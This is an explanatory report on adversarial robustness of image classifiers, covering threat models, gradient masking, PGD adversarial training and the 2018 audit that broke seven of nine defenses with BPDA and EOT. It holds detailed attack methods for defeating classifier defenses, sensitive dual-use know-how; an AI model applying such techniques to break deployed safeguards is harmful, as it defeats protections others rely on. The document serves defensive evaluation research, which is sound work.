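# Adversarial defenses that survived adaptive evaluation, and what distinguished them

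## What it means for a defense to survive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and many defenses have been proposed since. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing such defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that few had withstood attacks designed specifically for them, and that most papers proposing a defense soon turned out to be wrong. A few defenses did keep roughly the robustness their designers claimed. Studying what set them apart first requires a fair way to identify them, which is hard because a defense can appear robust when it isn't.

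In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed every value in the image up or down by about one step on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

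They chose the direction of each nudge using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) changes as each input value increases. They raised input values with a positive rate and lowered those with a negative one. The change is ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss and ε is the size of the nudge.

Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving every input by ε, each in the direction of its own weight's sign, shifts the score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. Images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset used in much of this research, have 3,072 values each (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Changing each value by 0.03 in this way shifts the score by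 more than 90 times the average weight magnitude. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same arithmetic to apply, and the success of an attack that takes so little computation supports their argument.

### How small is "slightly"?

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an image by its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, set the budgets, or maximum allowed changes, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Both budgets were already common in the literature and are meant to be small enough that the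 image's true label stays the same.

An ℓ∞ budget of eps = 8/255 lets the attacker move each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can do this to all 3,072 values at once, each in its own direction. (Some papers write the same budget as 0.031.)

The ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes across the image. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can move a single value by half the full range, about 127 levels, or move every value by about 2.3 levels. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Moving one value by 127 levels far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8, while moving every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. So a robustness figure for one distance does not carry over to the other, and a defense can do well on one and badly on the other.

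### What the attacker knows and may do

The distance and its budget are part of the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change and by how much. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker may change the whole image, since that is enough to fool any classifier.

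The attacker's goal is usually just a wrong answer of any kind. Sometimes it is one particular wrong answer, which is harder to get.

Evaluations usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defense. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. The defender may still hold something like a key, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

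A threat model should not include small limits on the attacker's computing time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that if fooling one model takes one second and fooling another takes ten, the second is no more robust. Their example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Others can try to refute this claim because it specifies the accuracy, the distance metric, the perturbation budget and the attacker's level of access.

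The accuracy in such a claim is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An input counts toward the true robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Designers should report both, because a defense can gain robustness by making more mistakes on unaltered inputs, which may not be worthwhile where attacks are rare and do little harm. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, reports that the most recent robust models come closer to ordinary clean accuracy than the early ones did, but that the gap remains substantial.

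One could object that no real attacker works this way. Someone trying to get malware past a filter cares only about whether the program still runs, not about ℓ∞ distance. Carlini and colleagues concede that these threat models are "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against looser and more realistic ones too. That seems right, but good results within 8/255 are only a necessary condition for broader robustness, and far from a sufficient one.

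### Why a failed attack proves little

Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that works to refute the claim.

In principle one could settle the matter by computing the true robust accuracy. In practice this is hopeless for networks of any size: Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. So evaluators run an attack, which is a search for a bad point inside the budget, and count the images on which the search fails. Some of those images may have no bad point. On others the search may simply have missed it, because the steps were too large, or too few, or because it was following the wrong signal. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound takes a proof, called a certificate, that no permitted change can alter the model's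 answer on a given image. The true value lies between the two:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best attack so far

The upper bound can be very loose. Defensive distillation, an early defense that trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), then designed three attacks that succeeded every time against the same defense, which showed that the 0.5% had measured only the quality of the older attacks.

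The attack must therefore be tailored to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fully specified, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. Running the strongest existing attack at its default settings does not count, because its designers tuned it against earlier defenses. Evaluators should also combine the results of their attacks, counting the defense as having failed on an image if any attack succeeds. If two attacks each leave 60% of the images correctly classified but break entirely different ones, only 20% survive both.

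### Gradient masking

The most common reason a defense falsely appears robust is gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defense's design necessarily has this effect.

For example, suppose a model's input x is a number between 0 and 1, and its score for "cat" is x rounded down to the nearest tenth. The model classifies the input as "cat" if the score is at least 0.5, and as "dog" otherwise. Suppose also that a dog has x = 0.46 and an attacker can change x by up to 0.05. The score is constant near 0.46, so its gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient leaves x unchanged. An evaluator who runs only that attack will record the input as robust. But the attacker can raise x to anywhere from 0.50 to 0.51, where the model classifies it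 as "cat".

An attacker who knows about the staircase has an easy remedy. For the purpose of choosing a direction, replace it with the straight ramp that runs through it, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. The ramp points to the right, the attacker moves to 0.50, and the real model gives the wrong answer. Even blind guessing would do here, since one random point in ten within the budget works. (Guessing gets much worse in thousands of dimensions, where random nudges mostly cancel out.)

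Thermometer encoding is a defense that uses step functions to replace each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on ten levels becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to rounding down a set of smooth ramp functions, and they used the gradients of those ramps to attack it.

An attacker does not need to know where the steps in a classifier's output are. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes a classifier that outputs only its top label, without probabilities. A tiny change to the input no longer changes the output, so the gradient is gone, but the classifier still gets wrong every image it got wrong before. An attacker can train a substitute model that has a gradient, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the original, where they very often work too.

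Evaluators can catch gradient masking by comparing direct attacks with adversarial examples transferred from other models. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so direct attacks should do at least as much damage as transferred ones. *SOAR* (2020), which proposed adding a penalty to the training loss, includes a case where they did far less. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one version of the method kept 89.24% accuracy under a direct gradient attack, close to its clean accuracy, but only 2.86% under transferred examples. On average, only 1,043 of the 3,072 entries in its gradient were nonzero, whereas all 3,072 were nonzero for a model trained on attacked images.

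Another warning sign is an attack with an unlimited budget that still fails on some images. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) states that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when the attack is replaced with a stronger one. Croce and colleagues excluded models from their leaderboard if their gradients are zero by design, partly because no standard attack measures the robustness of such models reliably. They also knew of no defense relying only on zero gradients that had achieved competitive robustness.

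### The test for survival

A defense survives if the robust accuracy its designers originally claimed is close to the lowest figure anyone has since obtained under the same threat model.

The second figure has to come from later work, because designers are poor judges of their own defenses even when they try hard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defenses with existing techniques and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The designers had run their own adaptive evaluations of nearly all these defenses, but they had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defense, without rethinking it for their own.

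A fair evaluation uses the same threat model as the defense's claim. If a defense claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with small ℓ∞ changes outside that budget exposes the limit of the claim but does not refute it. Carlini and colleagues use nearly this example, and they call such results important and useful because they show how little the defense may help in practice.

Survival in this sense is a matter of degree. A defense that claimed 50% robust accuracy and now stands at 46% has mostly survived, but one that fell from 80% to 30% has not, even if 30% is better than nothing. The size of the claim also matters, because a defense that claims 15% and keeps 15% survives fully but is close to useless. A defense that nobody has attacked does not count as having survived. This is a practical concern because an earlier public list of robustness claims relied on outsiders to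 submit attacks, and Croce and colleagues found that too few did.

Without a proof, a defense's survival is provisional, because a later attack may succeed. A certificate holds even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only for the specific images it was computed for and only within the stated perturbation budget.

The defenses that have survived adaptive evaluation so far include adversarial training with projected gradient descent (training a model on attacked versions of its own inputs), several of its successors, and two families of certified methods. This report compares them with the many that failed, especially those in a 2018 audit of nine defenses, to identify what the survivors had that the others lacked. It then examines whether any method for making open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download and alter) resistant to tampering has the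 same qualities.

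## PGD adversarial training

Early adversarial training attacked the training images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) replaced FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber et al., 2018) described PGD adversarial training as the only defense that researchers then considered effective.

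### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues started by writing down what a robust model should achieve, and derived the training method from that:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an image, y is its true label and L is the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the threat model permits, and E is the average over the data. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the defender's is the outer minimum, choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any permitted change can fool the model. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only δ = 0.

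For a linear classifier, one can solve the inner problem by hand. Suppose an input has three values, the weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and a positive score gives the right answer. The input's margin, the amount by which its score exceeds zero, is 0.3. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of eps = 0.1 lowers the first value by 0.1, raises the second by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.1. These changes reduce the margin by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The total reduction is eps times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, so the margin falls to −0.05 and the classifier misclassifies the input.

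Doubling every weight would not help, because it would double both the margin and the amount an attack can reduce it. An attack can flip the answer when eps exceeds the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 0.086 here. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore favours weights that give a large margin relative to their size, and discourages the model from relying on many weak clues at once.

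### The attack and the training loop

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. Each step moves the current image xₜ to

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted set. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection just clips each value. If a pixel's upper limit is 128 and a step takes it to 129, the projection puts it back at 128. FGSM is the same procedure with one big step, starting from the original image. The advantage of many small steps is that the attack recomputes the gradient as it goes, so it can follow a loss surface that bends.

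For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels out of 255, training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, move every value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and clip. Do this seven times.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
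5. Go on to the next batch.

The attack runs once per image in each pass through the data. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in trying several starting points per pass, since each image gets a new one in the next pass.

### Why the weight update is legitimate

The update in step 4 needs justification because it treats the attacked images as fixed, even though the worst attack changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which the update can ignore this dependence.

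On a graph of the loss against one of the model's weights, each possible attack gives a curve, and the worst-case loss is the upper outline of all these curves. Wherever a single curve lies on top, the outline has the same slope as that curve. So to find which way to move the weight, it is enough to find the worst attack, hold it fixed and take the slope of its curve.

The theorem's assumptions hold only approximately for neural networks. It requires a smooth loss, but ReLU and max-pooling units put kinks in the loss. This is a minor problem because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of input changes, within which PGD's result has the highest loss. The update then makes progress against a weaker attacker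 than the one in the threat model.

The theorem also doesn't support the paper's corollary, that the gradient at any worst attack gives a direction of improvement, when attacks tie for worst. Suppose two attacks have losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ, and the weight θ is currently 0. Both attacks are then equally bad, and lowering θ to counter the first makes the second worse. Near-ties seem to be common in practice, since the paper's experiments found many different attacks of almost equal strength on the same image. The better argument for the shortcut is that the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout training.

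### Does PGD find the worst case?

The method depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the permitted box around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

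The PGD runs reached tightly clustered final losses, with no extreme outliers, but they ended at different maxima. These lay about as far apart as random points in the box, at angles close to 90° from one another, and the loss dipped along the line between any two. Each image therefore had a great many distinct attacks with about the same loss. That loss was much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

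From this they conjecture that no attacker who relies only on gradients of the loss will find significantly better attacks than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all such "first-order" attackers. They compare this to cryptography, where a scheme only has to withstand adversaries with realistic computing power. They concede that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist where gradient methods are unlikely to find them.

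The experiment is good evidence that more restarts of PGD would add little. It is weaker evidence that PGD finds the true worst case, because all 100,000 runs used the same algorithm and could fail in the same way. On a staircase-shaped loss, for example, repeated runs could also agree closely and all be wrong. Only different kinds of attack can rule this out. Schott and colleagues tested ℓ∞ changes to the MNIST model with attacks that estimate the gradient numerically and attacks transferred from a substitute model. None of these reduced accuracy below 89% at eps = 0.3, and all their attacks combined reduced it to 88%.

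### Why one step fails

Adversarial training with FGSM is several times cheaper, and in the linear example it would be perfect, since the gradient there is the same everywhere. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and measured its accuracy with a budget of 8 levels:

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
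| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on unaltered ones, which suggests that something is wrong with the attack. Against PGD it got every image wrong, slightly worse than a network with no defense.

Training can lower the loss on FGSM examples either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface near each image so that FGSM's single step leads to a harmless point. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes the second outcome as a degenerate solution, in which the model's gradients produce "easy" adversarial examples that barely affect training. PGD makes this unintended gradient masking much harder to achieve, because the attack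 computes a new gradient after every small step.

With smaller budgets, the loss is often close to linear across the whole box, and Mądry and colleagues found FGSM to be a reasonable attack to train against in that case. Fast adversarial training can also give some robustness at 8 levels. RobustBench lists two later methods at 43.21% and 43.93% robust accuracy.

### Why capacity matters

A robust classifier must give the same answer throughout a box around each image. A simple boundary that separates the images may cut through many of these boxes. Separating the boxes takes a more complicated boundary, and so a larger network than an ordinary classifier needs.

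Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny network (two filters in its first layer and four in its second) and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify unaltered digits well, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew.

The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. Making the PGD-trained network's layers ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The extra capacity mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training.

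### The claims and how they held up

Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On MNIST, they reported 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, at eps = 0.3 with pixel values from 0 to 1. A weaker attack, with 40 steps and one start, had left 93.2%, so they lowered their own MNIST result by about four points by using more steps and restarts.

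Direct attacks also lowered accuracy more than transferred ones, as expected when gradients are informative. Accuracy was 64.2% on CIFAR-10 and 95.7% on MNIST against adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network.

They then published their code and invited other researchers to attack both networks. In the first phase of the *mnist challenge* they kept the weights secret, and the best transferred attack left 92.76% accuracy. In October 2017 they released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks, with their own PGD attack (100 steps, 50 restarts) as the baseline, which left 89.62% accuracy. The strongest submission, in August 2021, lowered accuracy to 88.00%, fooling the network on 162 more of the 10,000 test images than the baseline had. The challenge closed to submissions the following May.

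On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists the released model at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard test, which is a fixed set of strong attacks. The AutoAttack figure is less than two points below the original claim. Both claims comfortably survived, and Athalye and colleagues' 2018 audit did not break the method either.

MNIST is the less impressive of the two cases. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a shift of 0.3 leaves black and white easy to tell apart, and a crude defense can exploit this. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits whose pixels they had rounded to black or white. It kept 64% accuracy at eps = 0.3, against 88% for the PGD-trained model, but fooling either model on half the images took a change of the same size, 0.34.

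### What it costs

Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images dropped from 95.2% to 87.3%. On MNIST, it dropped only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

Training also takes roughly eight times as long per batch as ordinary training, because each of the seven attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update. The MNIST recipe uses 40 attack steps, so it takes about 41 times as long.

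Even with this tradeoff, the CIFAR-10 model misclassifies more than half the test images under attack. Mądry and colleagues called its robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and hoped that larger networks would improve it.

### Outside the threat model

All these figures are for ℓ∞ changes within the budget used in training, and robustness can disappear quickly beyond it. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply soon after eps = 0.3. Schott and colleagues found that the model classified 88% of images correctly at 0.3 but only half at 0.34.

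Training with a larger budget did not fix this. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3 it reached 98.16% clean accuracy and 91.14% under the PGD attack used in training. At 0.4 both figures fell to 11.35%, about what a network would score by naming the same digit every time. At budgets of 0.5 and above, no defense could do better under attack, because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. That limit doesn't apply at 0.4, where the collapse looks more like the failure of small networks against strong attacks.

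Sharma and Chen also attacked the original model without any ℓ∞ limit. Their method keeps the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) and the ℓ2 distance small, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels. Examples made on three undefended networks fooled the PGD-trained model 94.5% of the time. The largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.97, almost the full range from black to white, so the result does not refute a claim about eps = 0.3. They argued that the altered digits remain easy to read, so an ℓ∞ limit is a poor measure of what a person would notice.

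However, one of the original paper's side claims failed. Mądry and colleagues had also tested the MNIST model using PGD with an ℓ2 budget, and reported quite good accuracy up to a distance of 4.5. Schott and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack, which uses the model's final answers but not its gradients. It fooled the model on half the images with changes of ℓ2 length 1.4 or less, whereas the original paper's plot had suggested this would take a distance above 5. Within a distance of 1.5, the model's accuracy was 88% under a gradient-based attack, 37% under the Boundary Attack, and 35% under all their ℓ2 attacks combined. An undefended network was fooled on half the images at a distance of 1.1, so the defense had added very little ℓ2 robustness.

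PGD training made the network less robust to an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. With 12 pixels changed, the PGD-trained model got every image wrong, while the undefended network still classified 19% correctly.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) traced the false ℓ2 result to the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that this layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three set to zero any pixel below some threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, which leaves it under the threshold and has no effect. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single pixel enough to cross the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel reaches it, so gradient-based attacks get no guidance. PGD training itself created these flat regions in the loss. The network is robust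 within the ℓ∞ budget, but the same filters make it look robust outside that budget when it isn't.

Robustness also transferred poorly on CIFAR-10, as it had on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy against them. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between such a change and an ℓ1 change of up to 2000/255, accuracy fell to 16.4%. When the choice was between the ℓ∞ change and a small rotation and shift of the image, accuracy fell to 8.7%. Robustness transferred better in the other direction, with a network trained only on ℓ1 changes keeping 53.4% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacks.

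They also proved that for some data a conflict between norms is unavoidable. In their construction, an input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and d weak features, each of which is very noisy and leans only slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and an average lean of 0.02, their sum averages 200 in the direction of the label, so it is a good predictor. An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 per feature can move the sum by 400 and reverse it, but barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 budget of 2 is just enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier is therefore vulnerable to the ℓ1 attacker if it relies on the strong feature, and to the ℓ∞ attacker if it relies on the weak ones. They proved that no classifier can have an error below 50% averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving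 the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such results need not carry over to real images, which are far more complicated.

One remedy is to train on several kinds of attack at once, using whichever is worst for each image. On CIFAR-10 this gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 changes, compared with 71.0% and 66.2% for networks trained and tested on ℓ∞ alone and ℓ1 alone. The combination therefore worked, but accuracy was at least five points lower and each training batch required an extra attack. On MNIST it largely failed. A network trained on PGD-style attacks in the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms appeared robust to all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% when Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that use no gradients. Even with this training, the network had again learned thresholds that masked its gradients.

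## The 2018 audit of nine defenses

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses in their 2018 audit, including PGD adversarial training. They chose from the papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They took every paper that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, so they could not pick easy targets. They left out two defenses with proofs and one whose designers claimed robustness only against attackers who cannot see inside the model. They included a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), although its designers had meant it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense.

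The auditors tested each defense with white-box attacks within its own threat model. The attacker knew how the defense drew its random numbers, but not which numbers it would draw. Each attack ran until it stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, any wrong answer on a test image counted as a success. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, the auditors used 1,000 random images, and an attack succeeded only if the model gave a particular wrong answer, chosen at random for each image. They used this stricter criterion because many ImageNet classes are similar, so making a model mistake a German shepherd for a Dobermann would be weak evidence against a defense.

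Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The auditors counted six of those as complete failures and Defense-GAN as a partial failure. The two that held were both forms of adversarial training.

| Defense | What it does | Dataset and budget | Claimed | In the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
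| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| LID | Flags inputs that lie unusually far from their neighbours | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
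| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | over 95% | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another model's attacked images | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

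The percentages are accuracy under attack, and a dash means that the audit quotes no comparable claim. The ℓ2 budgets are averages per pixel, so they are on a different scale from RobustBench's budget of 0.5. The audit's 47% for PGD training is slightly above the designers' own 45.8% because both are upper bounds from different attacks.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step with no useful slope, like the staircase in thermometer encoding. The audit handled them with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which generalises the trick of replacing a staircase with a ramp. The attack runs the image through the real model to get the loss, and uses the smooth substitute only when working backwards to find the gradient. When the auditors used the substitute in both directions, the attack on thermometer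 encoding became many times less effective.

The designers' own attack reduced thermometer encoding's accuracy to 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at about half that budget, so the encoding alone added no measurable robustness.

The substitute can be very crude. Many defenses clean up the image before classifying it, and the cleaned image looks much like the input, so the attacker can simply leave the cleaning step out of the backward pass. This was enough against JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels, two of the five input transformations in the table.

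**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image. The random resizing defense enlarges a 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at random inside a 331×331 black square, which allows 12,528 arrangements. A change that fools the classifier in one arrangement may fail in another, and a gradient computed for one arrangement is not a reliable way to find changes that work in the others.

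The designers tested their defense against an attack that used a small fixed set of arrangements, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) avoids going through all the arrangements by sampling a few new ones at random at each step, averaging their gradients and moving in the average direction. If the samples are independent, averaging ten of them shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of about three. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted only if the model gave the wrong answer ten times out of ten.

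**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long chain of computations before it classifies the image. The gradient through the chain is the product of the slopes of its steps, so it can become too small or too large to be much use to an attack. With 100 steps of slope 0.9 the product is about 0.00003, and with 100 steps of slope 1.1 it is nearly 14,000.

PixelDefend uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to adjust the input step by step towards the most probable image within a small distance of it. This was meant to remove the attacker's changes, on the assumption that adversarial examples are improbable images. The designers considered an attack that computes gradients through all of these steps, but rejected it as requiring too much computation and being too likely to suffer from vanishing gradients. Because PixelDefend's output is always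 close to its input, the auditors could use BPDA to compute gradients as if the entire procedure did nothing. Accuracy fell from the claimed 46% to 9%.

The auditors' more general method for dealing with long chains is reparameterization, which means searching only among images that the cleaning procedure would leave unchanged. They tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The generator turns a short list of numbers into an image, so the attacker can search over those numbers and avoid the chain. The auditors found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, with average changes only about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

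That should have defeated Defense-GAN, but the real defense finds the closest image by an approximate search. Given one of the generator's own images, the search often returned a slightly different one, which undid the attack. The auditors then used BPDA, which fooled the model on 45% of the images. The defense's success on the other 55% therefore owes more to the imprecision of its search than to the principle behind it.

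In several of these cases, the designers' own results included a warning sign. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed, but the Defense-GAN designers' unlimited attack succeeded less than 5% of the time against the strongest version of their defense. The LID designers' unlimited attack never succeeded, even though they had adapted it to evade the detector. The auditors ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the undefended classifier got wrong with high confidence. LID passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

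### When adversarial training made things worse

The thermometer encoding paper made its strongest claim for a version combined with adversarial training, which it reported to be 80% accurate at 0.031. PGD training alone reaches a little under 50%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the paper's own attack, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA, so the combination was much less robust than adversarial training without the encoding.

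The attack used in training explains most of this. PGD cannot follow a gradient through the encoding, so the designers built a substitute that searched over the encoded values, and trained against seven steps of it. The substitute was weak. On the model without adversarial training, it left 50% of the images correctly classified, even though every image had an adversarial example within the budget.

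This is a milder form of the failure that Mądry and colleagues saw when they trained on single-step attacks. The model gained some robustness, since 30% is well above zero, but the encoding made it about 20 points less robust than it would have been with ordinary PGD training.

The designers' own tests had shown a clear sign of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced their model's accuracy to 67%, 13 points lower than under their direct attack.

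PixelDefend did no better in combination. Adding it to an adversarially trained classifier gave no robustness beyond what the classifier already had.

### Cascade adversarial training

The other survivor gets much less attention than PGD training. Cascade adversarial training tries to get the benefit of many-step attacks without running them throughout training. It works in two stages:

1. Train a first model, and make adversarial examples for it with a many-step attack.
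2. Add those examples to the training data of a second model, and otherwise attack this second model with cheap single-step attacks as it trains.

An extra term in the loss encourages the second model to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version.

Cascade training's designers claimed about 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, and the auditors lowered that only slightly, to 15%. PGD training keeps more than 70% at the same budget. Cascade training is therefore a poor defense, which is not very surprising given what single-step training did to Mądry and colleagues' network.

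The claim survived because the designers had tested their model with the strong optimisation-based attack that Carlini and Wagner developed against defensive distillation, and so had claimed only a low number. If they had used only a single-step attack, they would probably have published a far higher number, and theirs would have been the eighth broken defense in the audit.

### Two later audits

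Tramèr and colleagues estimated that designers tested almost no defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They studied thirteen defenses to find out whether this had solved the problem. They chose the defenses from three leading conferences, picking each defense to illustrate a different idea, and fixed the list before they knew the results.

The attacks broke all thirteen defenses and left most no more robust than an undefended model. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The sample was not random, so the result does not estimate how often defenses fail, but it suggests that running some adaptive attack is not enough to evaluate a defense.

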